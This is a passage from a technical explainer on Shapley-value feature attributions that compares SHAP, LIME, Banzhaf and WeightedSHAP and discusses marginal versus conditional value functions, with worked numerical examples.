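Pintér illustrates the method with three players who earn nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 3 together, players 1 and 3 earn 1, players 2 and 3 earn 2, and all three earn 3. Player 2's share can be found by changing the game in two steps. The first step raises the joint earnings of players 1 and 3 to 2 and those of all three to 4. This leaves player 2's marginal contributions unchanged and makes players 1 and 2 interchangeable. The second step lowers the joint earnings of players 1 and 2 to 2 and those of all three to 3. This leaves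 player 3's marginal contributions unchanged and makes all three players interchangeable, so each gets 1. Player 3 must therefore also get 1 of the 4 earned after the first step, and players 1 and 2 split the remaining 3 equally. Player 2 gets 1.5 in that game, and therefore also in the original one.

Both proofs rely on other games, so the result applies to a rule for explaining many models, not to a single explanation. If a rule had to explain only Fisher's COVID-19 estimate, any three numbers that add up to 0.88 would satisfy the properties, because no two of the facts are interchangeable and there is no second model for the consistency property to apply to. The result also takes the value function as given, and a different way of filling in missing facts can change every Shapley value.

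### The missing symmetry condition

Lundberg and Lee's 2016 workshop paper included symmetry alongside efficiency and monotonicity. Their 2017 theorem names only local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and they wrongly describe symmetry, Young's remaining condition, as redundant in this setting.

Van Batenburg (2025), in the thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample with two features. A model's output is 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are 1.5 each. A different rule is to remove feature 1 first and feature 2 second for every model, and credit each with the drop in output. Feature 1 then gets 3 − 1 = 2, and feature 2 gets 1 − 0 = 1.

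This rule satisfies all three properties in the 2017 theorem and violates only symmetry. The attributions add up to 3, as local accuracy requires. Missingness holds because the general rule gives missing features zero, and neither feature is missing from this input. Consistency holds because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it can't fall if none of the feature's marginal contributions falls.

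Fisher proves more generally that any weighted average of the marginal contributions across orders satisfies both local accuracy and consistency, as long as the weights are not negative, add up to 1 and stay the same for every model. Local accuracy holds because the contributions in each order add up to the right total, and consistency holds because a weighted average cannot fall if none of its parts falls. Equal weights give the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on one order gives van Batenburg's rule.

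Not all rules that satisfy the 2017 conditions have this form, a question Fisher left open, and an example with two features shows why. Suppose a rule gives feature 1 the larger of its two marginal contributions and feature 2 the smaller of its two. These always come from the same order, so they add up to the right total, and neither can fall unless one of the marginal contributions it is chosen from falls. For the sickness score, with fever as feature 1, the rule gives 5 and −3, as if fever had come first. For van Batenburg's model it gives 2 and 1, as if feature 2 had come first, and no fixed weighting of the orders gives both results.

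Linearity excludes rules of this kind. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 theorem by Weber that every rule meeting four conditions is a weighted average over orders. The conditions are efficiency, linearity, the null-player condition, and a requirement that no player gets a negative share if adding players never lowers the value. Adding symmetry makes the weights equal.

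The error in the 2017 proof comes from swapping two features. Consistency can be used to compare feature i's attribution in the original model with its attribution in a model where i and j have exchanged roles. To compare i and j within the original model, the proof must also assume that exchanging their roles exchanges their attributions, so that the features' names make no difference. Fisher notes that this assumption is stronger than symmetry, the condition the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

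The formula printed in the theorem has a separate indexing error. It sums over coalitions that include feature i but uses the weights for coalitions that exclude it. When all M features are present, the weight of the full coalition contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Van Batenburg tests the formula on an input with two features present and one missing, where the output is 0 with no features, 1 with one and 2 with both. The printed weights give each present feature 1/2 instead of 1, which violates local accuracy. According to Fisher, Lundberg and Lee list the error in their errata. Their paper prints the correct weights in its description of Shapley regression values.

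Van Batenburg's repaired theorem adds symmetry, and applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present. The restriction matters because the original conditions can conflict. Suppose feature 2 is missing from the input, but the value function treats features 1 and 2 alike. Missingness requires feature 2 to have an attribution of zero, and symmetry then requires the same for feature 1, even if its presence changed the output. The restriction removes this conflict, and Young's theorem then shows that the Shapley value is the only solution.

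The repair does not change the Shapley values that SHAP aims to compute, because they give all orders equal weight. But anyone arguing for them now has to defend equal weighting as a separate assumption, because the other conditions do not imply it.

### When orders deserve unequal weights

Fisher's main example is a suspected arm fracture. A doctor examines the arm for pain and swelling, and also orders an x-ray. If the examination comes first, it can greatly change the estimated probability of a fracture, but after an x-ray it may add nothing. Doctors almost always examine the arm first, but the Shapley value gives half the weight to the order that starts with the x-ray, so it can understate what examinations contribute in practice.

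In the COVID-19 example, the swab would usually come last, because clinics rarely take one before checking for fever and cough. Counting only the two orders that end with the swab raises fever's attribution from 0.072 to 0.10, which makes fever appear about 40 percent more informative. The attribution of having no cough goes from −0.033 to −0.05. The swab's attribution falls only slightly, from 0.842 to 0.83, and the ranking stays the same.

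Fisher also argues that symmetry is easier to justify for teams than for features. If one worker costs more to recruit than another, the employer can subtract the cost from the team's proceeds before dividing them, and after that the order of recruitment is arbitrary. A clinic can't subtract the price of an x-ray from the probability of a fracture, because a probability isn't in dollars. The order in which doctors take measurements often reflects what each measurement costs, and weighting all orders equally discards that information.

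If one feature is known to influence another, an analyst may also want to count only the orders in which the cause comes first. Lee and colleagues make a similar case for methods that use Shapley values to divide credit among training examples. If one example is a copy of another, weighting all orders equally splits the credit between them, even though the copy adds nothing new. Counting only the orders in which the original comes first gives the copy credit only for what it adds once the original is included.

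Their method excludes all player orders that violate strict rules of precedence, then uses adjustable weights to make some of the remaining orders more likely than others. A higher weight tends to move a player later in the order, so its contribution is measured when it joins a larger coalition. With equal weights and no rules of precedence, the method gives the ordinary Shapley value.

The choice depends on what the explanation is for. A hospital that wants to know how much each test helps its doctors has good reason to follow the order in which they use the tests. Someone debugging a classifier that receives all its inputs at once has no such order, and Fisher considers equal weights a reasonable default there. The same is true of an image, whose pixels reach the model together.

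Unequal weights can also hide a feature's influence. Suppose a lender's model uses two features that carry the same information, one of them legally sensitive, and either is enough to produce the refusal. With equal weights, the two share the credit. If the lender always puts the sensitive feature last, that feature gets zero credit, even though the model uses it. Symmetry prevents this, which is a strong argument for it when whoever chooses the order has an interest in the result.

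An analyst who uses unequal weights can at least show how much they affect the attributions. Lee and colleagues propose "priority sweeping", which varies one player's weight while holding everything else fixed and records how the attributions change. If an attribution stays nearly constant over the whole range, that weight has little effect on it.

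## Which of these properties LIME breaks, and whether it matters

When LIME and SHAP fit a linear function to the same masked inputs, any difference between their attributions comes from the weights, the penalty and the selection of features. Lundberg and Lee concluded that LIME's choices violate "local accuracy and/or consistency". Changing these choices one at a time shows that LIME always violates local accuracy, but whether it is consistent depends on its weighting kernel.

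### Local accuracy fails because every weight is finite

A model with three features might output 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present, and 0 otherwise. Feature 3 has no effect, so its Shapley value is 0. Features 1 and 2 each get 0.5, because the output rises when the second of them is added, and each is added second in half of the orders.

LIME can fit its linear function to all eight masks of this model. At the default width of 0.25, it gives the full mask a weight of 1, each mask that keeps two features 0.76, each mask that keeps one 0.24, and the empty mask 0.0003.

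| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Constant | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.008 | −0.63 | 0.92 |
| LIME, ridge penalty of 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| LIME, one feature selected | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Without a penalty, LIME's explanation gives 0.92 for the complete input, where the model gives 1. The error is larger with all features removed, where the model gives 0 but LIME's constant is −0.63. The three attributions therefore add up to 1.55 instead of 1, the difference between the model's two outputs. Both errors occur because LIME fits the full and empty masks like any others, allowing errors there if they reduce the errors elsewhere.

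Forcing the fit to be exact on those two masks restores local accuracy, but it isn't enough to produce Shapley values. If the other six masks keep LIME's weights, the attributions become 0.59, 0.59 and −0.17. They add up to 1, but the irrelevant feature gets a substantial negative score. Producing Shapley values also requires different weights on those six masks.

The ridge penalty pulls the attributions further from the total. Its effect shrinks as the number of masks grows, because the sum of squared errors increases while the penalty stays the same. A penalty of 1 cuts the two main attributions from 0.77 to 0.31 when the fit includes each of the eight masks once, but only to 0.76 when it includes 1,000 masks.

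Feature selection causes a bigger problem in this example. If the user asks for one feature, LIME has to drop either feature 1 or feature 2, although the model treats them alike. This violates symmetry as well as local accuracy, and a reader could not tell that the missing feature was just as necessary as the listed one.

LIME can violate local accuracy by a wide margin on images. For the shape detector that Garreau and Mardaoui studied, LIME with a wide kernel gives a coefficient of about 1/2^(q−1) to each of the q superpixels that contain part of the shape, while the Shapley value gives each 1/q. LIME's coefficients add up to about 1/2 for four superpixels and only 0.02 for ten, although the detector outputs 1 in both cases.

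This can also change the ranking. Suppose the shape contains four superpixels, and the model adds 0.2 to the detector's output if a separate, fifth superpixel is present. The Shapley value ranks each of the four (0.25) above the fifth (0.2). LIME with a wide kernel ranks the fifth (0.2) above each of the four (0.125), although removing any of the four from the complete image would lower the model's output five times as much as removing the fifth.

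### Consistency depends on the kernel

There is a version of LIME that is consistent. It draws masks by keeping each feature independently with probability 1/2, uses the squared Euclidean distance in the kernel and has no penalty. Each removed feature then multiplies the weight by the same factor, exp(−1/σ²). The weight of a mask is a product with one factor per feature, and the fit has the same limit as Tan and colleagues' GLIME, which keeps each feature with probability

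p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and weights all masks equally. A very wide kernel gives p = 1/2. A width of 1 gives p = 0.73, and p approaches 1 as the kernel narrows.

When the weights factorize in this way, knowing that a mask keeps feature i gives no information about the other features. The regression then has nothing to disentangle, and the coefficient of feature i is simply the average output with it minus the average output without it:

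φᵢ = Σ p^|S| (1 − p)^(M − 1 − |S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i

This is the weighted Banzhaf value, a feature's average marginal contribution when each other feature is present with probability p. It is named after John Banzhaf, who proposed the p = 1/2 version in a 1965 law review article on weighted voting. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) derive the general result in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* and credit the unweighted case to Hammer and Holzman.

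Like the Shapley value, the weighted Banzhaf value is consistent because it averages a feature's own marginal contributions with positive weights that don't depend on the model. It gives a null feature exactly zero, and it is symmetric because every feature has the same p. By Young's theorem, a symmetric and consistent rule that differs from the Shapley value can't be locally accurate. In the example with three features, features 1 and 2 each get p, because each adds 1 whenever the other is present, so their attributions add up to 2p instead of 1.

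Marichal and Mathonet also show that averaging the weighted Banzhaf value over all values of p between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value. Suppose each feature arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at moment p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p, so feature i's expected contribution is the weighted Banzhaf value. Random arrival times also put the features in a random order, and averaging feature i's contribution over these orders gives its Shapley value. In the example, the average of p over the interval is 1/2, which matches the Shapley value. Choosing a kernel width in this version of LIME therefore fixes one value of p, whereas the Shapley value averages over all of them.

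The default image software uses the cosine distance, and the resulting weights do not factorize. With three features, adding the first to an empty mask multiplies the weight by 714, adding the second multiplies it by 3.2, and adding the third multiplies it by 1.3. Whether a mask keeps feature 3 is therefore correlated with whether it keeps the others. A linear regression can correct for this correlation if the model is linear in the mask, but not if features interact. Some of the interaction between features 1 and 2 then ends up in feature 3's coefficient, which produces the 0.008.

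An attribution of 0.008 is harmless in itself, but it breaks both the null-feature condition and consistency, and it grows to 0.05 at a width of 0.5. Suppose LIME uses that width to explain a model that adds 0.04 when feature 3 is present and subtracts 1 when features 1 and 2 are both present. Feature 3 raises the output in every coalition, but LIME gives it −0.01. LIME would give feature 3 a higher attribution, 0, for a model that always outputs 0, even though all of the feature's marginal contributions are lower in that model.

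The sickness score can't show this fault because it has only two features. In that case, for any kernel whose weights depend only on the number of features kept, LIME's coefficient for a feature is a weighted average of that feature's two marginal contributions, so it is consistent.

The fault also nearly disappears on images with many superpixels. With 100 superpixels, each additional one multiplies the default weight by between 1.02 and 1.06 across nearly all the masks that LIME draws, so the weights almost factorize. For the same two-feature interaction, random variation among 1,000 masks would give an irrelevant superpixel a score of around 0.02 in either direction, far more than the kernel does. If a superpixel in a LIME explanation is puzzling, the sampling is therefore a more likely cause than the cosine distance.

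The following table assumes that LIME has seen enough masks for its coefficients to settle, with no penalty and no feature selection.

| Property | LIME with the default kernel | LIME with factorized weights | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | No | No | Yes |
| Consistency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Null feature gets zero | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

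GLIME belongs in the middle column if it has no penalty. The sampling in the original LIME paper doesn't belong there because it doesn't keep or drop each feature independently, so the Banzhaf result fails even with the Euclidean distance. A ridge penalty leaves the middle column unchanged if it doesn't apply to the constant term, because it then shrinks all the other coefficients by the same proportion.

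Some methods, such as the Saabas values discussed in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), have the opposite fault. Their attributions always add up to the right total but are not consistent. Saabas values explain a decision tree by following the input from the root to a leaf and crediting each feature with the change in the expected output at its split. Suppose all four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, so the average sickness score is 3. If the tree splits on fever first, the expected score goes from 3 to 3.5 and then to 2, which gives fever 0.5 and cough −1.5. A tree that splits on cough first computes the same scores but swaps the two attributions. Fever's attribution drops by 2 although no marginal contribution has changed.

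The paper infers that Saabas values are inconsistent because they differ from Shapley values. That inference is invalid, since van Batenburg showed with a counterexample that crediting features in one fixed order is consistent, though the results can also differ from Shapley values. Saabas values are inconsistent because the order comes from the tree and can change when the model does.

### Two different questions about one patient

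LIME's answer for the patient with fever and cough looks worse than it is. At the default width, the fit has a constant of 7.99 as well as the −2.99 for each symptom, so it gives this patient almost exactly the right score of 2. But it predicts a score of about 8 for someone with no symptoms, where the model gives 0.

A doctor who wants to know how the score would change if the cough went away should use LIME's attribution of −3, because the score would rise from 2 to 5. The Shapley value of 1 suggests that it would fall. But LIME's attributions can't explain why this patient's score is 2 points above a healthy person's, since both are negative and the difference is positive. The Shapley values divide the 2 points between the symptoms.

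LIME with a narrow kernel gives the effect of removing one feature from the complete input, while the Shapley value divides the difference in the model's output between the complete input and the empty one among all the features. Users see both as a list of positive and negative contributions and can't tell from the list which of the two it shows.

### The study of human intuition

Lundberg and Lee argued for the Shapley answer by asking people, assuming that a good explanation of a simple model should match that of a person who understands it. Besides the 30 people who divided the sickness score, 52 others heard a story about three men who together earned $5, based on the best quiz score among them. The men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and the participants divided the credit for the money. In both studies, the most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME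 or DeepLIFT.

For the quiz, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The team would have earned the first $4 with either of the two better players, so they split it, and the first man also gets the last dollar. LIME with the default width, all eight masks and no penalty gives $1.92, $0.92 and −$0.03, so the third man would owe a few cents.

The study is weak evidence that explanations should be locally accurate, because the researchers asked participants to divide a total. Anyone told to assign credit for $5 among three men will probably hand out all $5. If the researchers had asked how much the group would have lost without the second man, the right answer would have been $0, and SHAP's $2 would have looked wrong. The study also used only two toy problems, and the published comparison shows the most common answer but not how widely the answers varied.

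The two problems also don't distinguish the Shapley value from LIME with a very wide kernel. Both models contain interactions between pairs of features but none among three or more, and for such models the Banzhaf value with p = 1/2 is identical to the Shapley value. LIME with a very wide kernel would therefore also have given the symptoms 1 each and the men $3, $2 and $0. The participants rejected only LIME with a narrow kernel. A test of the Shapley value itself would need an example in which at least three features interact.

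*explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, raises a more general problem with this kind of evidence. It argues that researchers can show that explanation techniques work in simple settings where nobody needs them, but that any guarantees for deep networks with many features are of little use. The post compares this to the search for clustering algorithms with guarantees, which required assumptions so strong that the clusters would be obvious on inspection. People can check the credit for a quiz in their heads, but they have no similar intuition about the pixels of a photograph.

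### Giving up local accuracy on purpose

*WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) argues that explanations would often be better without local accuracy. Users mostly want to know which features matter most, and multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number breaks local accuracy without changing the ranking. Without local accuracy, a method can give some coalition sizes more total weight than others, whereas the Shapley value gives every size the same total weight. Unequal weights can help because contributions to large coalitions may carry more information than contributions to small ones, or the reverse.

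WeightedSHAP therefore chooses the weights to suit a goal the user sets. For fixed weights, its attributions satisfy the other three of Shapley's conditions. Game theorists call such rules semivalues. The weighted Banzhaf value is a semivalue, so LIME with factorized weights is one too.

Kwon and Zou mainly aim to recover the prediction from as few features as possible. They rank the features by the absolute size of their attributions, reveal them one at a time, and record how far the expected prediction is from the actual one at each step. The sum of these gaps is the recovery error. In a simulation with a linear model and 100 correlated features, this error was 1.65 for the Shapley value, 1.49 for the effect of removing each feature from the complete input, and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP.

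The effect of removal did better than the Shapley value here, but it was the hardest to estimate accurately. Kwon and Zou reported that its estimation error was 9.23, compared with 6.16 for the Shapley value and 7.90 for WeightedSHAP. Averaging over coalitions of different sizes reduces this noise.

They then tested gradient boosting models on four regression and four classification data sets, choosing among 13 sets of weights that included the Shapley value's. WeightedSHAP had a lower recovery error throughout. On fraud data, the 14 features it ranked highest were enough to reach an AUC of 0.995 (a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, where 1 is perfect), a level the Shapley ranking never reached. Choosing the weights took 0.18 seconds per prediction, compared with 20.7 seconds for estimating the marginal contributions.

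These results are less decisive than they look, because WeightedSHAP picks the weights that minimise the recovery error and the Shapley weights are among its options. Only estimation error could make it do worse than the Shapley weights on that measure. Recovery error is also a questionable measure of influence, as one of the paper's two-feature settings shows. The model is 1.5x₁ + x₂, and both features have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6. For an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, the prediction is −0.5.

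| | Expected prediction | Gap to the actual prediction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing revealed | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Only x₁ revealed | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Only x₂ revealed | −3.8 | 3.3 | −3.2 |

By Kwon and Zou's criterion, x₁ is more influential because revealing it leaves a smaller gap, so the Shapley ranking, which puts x₂ first, is wrong. But revealing either feature makes the estimate much worse than revealing nothing. The two features have strong opposite effects that nearly cancel, and the Shapley values describe this rather well.

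Learning the weights can also break consistency, because a semivalue is consistent only if its weights stay the same when the model changes. If an auditor relearns them for each version of a model, a feature's attribution can fall because the weights changed, even though its marginal contributions rose. Kwon and Zou note that there is no agreed measure of a good attribution and that different users may need different ones. Someone who wants a short list of predictive features has a good reason to use WeightedSHAP, but a lender who must account for all 20 points of a risk score does not.

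### What complete and linear attributions cannot tell

Other critics argue that the properties themselves don't give users what they expect. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that for some classifiers the Shapley value ranks irrelevant features above relevant ones. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction.

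A feature that is irrelevant to a prediction can still get a nonzero Shapley value. For example, a classifier outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 or x₂ is 0, and we want to explain its output of 1 when both features are 1. Because x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂, so x₂ is irrelevant here. But if missing values are equally likely to be 0 or 1, x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0.375 and x₂ gets −0.125.

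The negative score is reasonable as a measure of how each fact changes the expected output, because learning that x₂ is 1 lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5 when x₁ is unknown. It would mislead someone who wants to know which facts were needed for the decision. The null-feature condition does not require a score of zero here, since x₂ affects the output in some coalitions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a broader result about every attribution method that is linear and complete (another name for locally accurate), including SHAP and integrated gradients. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is for neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

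A model with a single feature illustrates the result. Say a lender's model computes a risk score from income alone, with a base value of 0.1 and a score of 0.3 for one applicant. Any complete method must attribute the difference of 0.2 to income. Whether earning slightly more would lower the applicant's score depends on the model's slope near their income. A flexible model can slope up or down there and still produce the same score and base value, so the attribution contains no information about the slope. Linearity extends this problem to models that sum a separate function of each feature, where each feature's attribution contains no information about the slope of its function.

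LIME has the same problem, even though it gives up local accuracy. With one feature there are only two masks, so without a penalty LIME's line passes through both outputs and gives income the same 0.2. For any sum of one-feature functions, LIME's fit is exact, and its attributions equal the Shapley values if both methods use the same fill-in. A narrower kernel doesn't help, because it gives more weight to masks that remove fewer features but still does not test a slightly higher income. The gradient does show how a slightly higher income would change the output, because it is the slope at the input, but it does not satisfy completeness.

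The theorem concerns only what methods that are both complete and linear reveal about a model's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem also establishes only what can happen in a rich class of models. It does not show that attributions are uninformative for a typical trained network, where the slope and the total effect may well agree in direction. Nor does it count against using the Shapley value to divide an output, because that use requires no knowledge of the slope.

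But the theorem is a serious warning for the many people who read attributions as advice about what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question first, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. The applicant's question takes two evaluations, one at the current income and one at a slightly higher one.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the failure of attributions on highly nonlinear models as unsurprising. It proves that they also fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead of single features. The three-feature example suggests why this can help. No additive explanation reproduces the model's eight outputs, but a single score of 1 for the pair of features 1 and 2, counted only when both are present, reproduces them all. Marichal and Mathonet (2014), in *Influence and Interaction Indexes for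 Pseudo-Boolean Functions*, similarly extend the Banzhaf value to groups by averaging the change in output when the whole group joins, which again gives the pair a score of 1. Finding the right groups is difficult because the number of possible groups grows as fast as the number of coalitions.

Correlated features cause a different problem when a model is retrained. Suppose income and spending are so closely correlated that a lender can train two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other on spending. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and spending first for the other. A method can give both models the same ranking only if it is wrong about one of them or leaves the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general version of this conflict and formalizes it in the proof checker Lean. The paper does not present it as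 a criticism of SHAP, which computes the right Shapley values for each model. It proposes averaging attributions over several trained models, which makes the ranking more stable. However, an applicant who asks why they were refused needs the attributions for the particular model the lender used.

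## What it means for a feature to be absent

Shapley's conditions determine the attributions only after someone has chosen a value function. A lender's model has no output for "income alone" until someone decides what to put in the other columns, and each choice gives a different value function with its own Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the uniqueness theorem therefore can't justify any one of these choices over the others.

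### Three value functions

Suppose a model estimates the risk of heart disease from height, weight and other measurements, and we want to remove the weight of a man who is two metres tall. We could replace his weight with a fixed value, such as 75 kg. We could also insert the weights of randomly chosen people, some of whom weigh only 45 kg, and average the model's outputs. Or we could do the same but draw the weights only from people who are also two metres tall.

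| Choice | Value function | Replacement for the removed features |
|---|---|---|
| Single reference | v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest) | Their values in one fixed input r |
| Marginal | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | Values from the data, whatever the kept features are |
| Conditional | v(S) = E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Values that occur together with the kept features |

Here x_S stands for the input's own values on the coalition S, "rest" marks the removed features, X is a random input from the data, and E is an average. Some papers call the marginal version interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold.

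Averaging single-reference attributions over many reference inputs drawn from the data gives the marginal attributions, because the Shapley value is linear. The marginal and conditional attributions generally differ when features are dependent, but they agree when features are independent, because knowing a man's height would then not help predict his weight.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average. But KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator they introduced in the same paper, fills in the removed features without regard to the kept ones, so it computes the marginal version. They presented this as an approximation that assumes independent features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the conditional form as standard, while Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) report in *shapr* that almost all software computes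 the marginal one. The term "SHAP values" may therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

The marginal average has two versions. KernelSHAP copies all the removed features from the same record, which preserves the relations between them, while Datta and colleagues draw each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with a model that multiplies two features, where both are 1 in half of the records and both are 0 in the rest. The base value is 0.5 if the features come from the same record and 0.25 if they are drawn separately.

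### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The simplest case where the choice matters is a model that ignores a duplicate feature. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and suppose x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both features have mean 0, and both equal 1 in the input to be explained.

| Coalition | Reference (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
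| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **1 and 0** | **1 and 0** | **0.5 and 0.5** |

The columns differ only in the row for x₂ alone. Under the conditional choice, x₂ being 1 implies that x₁ is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. As a result, x₂ gets half of the credit even though the model never uses it.

This is consistent with Shapley's null-player condition, because x₂ is not a null player in the conditional game. It raises the value of the empty coalition from 0 to 1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use a binary version of this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to explain that the condition holds for the game v but not for the model f. Because users care about the model, Sundararajan and Najmi state a separate condition, Dummy, which requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never changes f's output. The marginal and single-reference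 choices satisfy Dummy, but the conditional choice does not.

This also matters when features are correlated but not exact copies. In the previous section, the model 1.5x₁ + x₂ had two features with a correlation of 0.6, and its conditional attributions for the input (1, −2) were 2.7 and −3.2. The marginal attributions are 1.5 and −2, the values of the formula's two terms.

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that the conditional choice violates linearity, but their example depends on changing the list of features between models. Feature y gets an attribution of 22.5 in a model that uses only y, and zero in a model that uses only x, because y is left out of that game. In the sum of the two models, y gets 13.25 instead of the 22.5 that linearity requires. If both features are included in all three games, y gets 11.25 in the first model, 2 in the second and 13.25 in the sum, so linearity holds.

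A problem with conditional attributions, though, is that they can change when a redundant feature is added, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In the sickness example, if fever and cough are rare and unrelated, the four scores in the table (0, 5, 5 and 2) are almost exactly the conditional averages, and each symptom gets 1. Now suppose the patient's file records the cough in two columns that always agree. Knowing either column is as informative as knowing both, so fever contributes 5 if it comes first of the three and −3 otherwise. Its attribution becomes (5 − 3 − 3)/3 = −0.33, while each cough column gets 1.17. Adding the redundant column has changed fever's attribution from positive to negative, although every patient's score is the same as before.

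Marginal attributions don't have this problem if the model uses only one of the two columns. Fever and that column still get 1 each, and the unused column gets 0.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal average with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. A change in a person's height may go along with a change in weight, but typing a different height into a computer doesn't change the weight field. Only the entered numbers cause the output, so an explanation of the model should set the kept inputs and let the others vary as they normally do, which gives the marginal average. On this view, KernelSHAP's approximation was already correct, and the attempts to improve it by estimating conditional averages were a mistake.

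Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference. They prove that Shapley values computed against it are the only attributions that meet a list of conditions on the model itself. These include Dummy, linearity and a requirement that, if the output never falls when a feature's value rises, raising that value must not lower the feature's attribution. Users can also pick a reference that suits their question. For example, if a lender's reference applicant is the same age as the refused one, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. But users have to make this choice themselves, and often no reference is clearly best.

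Both are criticized mainly for running the model on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Filling in the third from another record almost always breaks that relation. The attributions then depend on the model's output for an input unlike any it was trained on, and that output may be arbitrary. Someone can even build a model to mislead explainers that query unrealistic inputs.

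Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99 percent of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to identify these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal explanations failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional explanations failed far less often.

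The errors arose because filling in features from other points mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers. The experiment is convincing on this point, but it favours the conditional method because Frye and colleagues generated the data themselves and so knew the conditional distributions exactly, which users almost never do.

Conditional attributions also show which features carry information about the outcome, even if the model gets that information from other features. Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the answers, and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results matched the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data.

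Kumar and colleagues regard the choice as a catch-22, because conditional attributions require a model of how all the features are related and marginal ones rely on unrealistic inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each option suits a different purpose. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model, so the attributions should be marginal, or "true to the model". A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes affect a disease wants to learn about the disease, so the attributions should be conditional, or "true to the data".

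They tested the first claim on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and reset up to ten of them, one at a time, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to inevitable. Their model was linear on the scale they measured, and for a linear model the marginal attribution of a feature is

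φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the coefficient and μᵢ the average. That is exactly how much the output changes when the feature returns to its average. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the same weakness, since they take this formula as the correct answer and then find that marginal attributions come closest to it.

The gene experiment was a fairer test because the correct answer did not depend on either attribution method. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they spread credit across the group. However, marginal attributions did about as well after they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net,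 a regression that also spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional attributions took six hours.

Conditional attributions can help an auditor detect discrimination, but they can also mislead. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional attributions still gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with the features in the model. They could similarly reveal that a lender's model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature it officially excludes, but the same score could lead an auditor to conclude that the model uses the sensitive feature directly. Reporting both marginal and conditional attributions would help, since a feature with a marginal attribution of zero and a large conditional one is probably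 acting through correlated features.

Two further proposals try to combine the approaches. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) relies on causal knowledge that many users lack. In the duplicate example, x₂ gets half the credit if it causes x₁, but none if x₁ causes x₂, because changing an effect does not change its cause. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the model's output by the probability of the input, so that implausible inputs count for little. The attributions then divide up this product instead of the prediction, which makes them harder to interpret.

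### Estimating the conditional average

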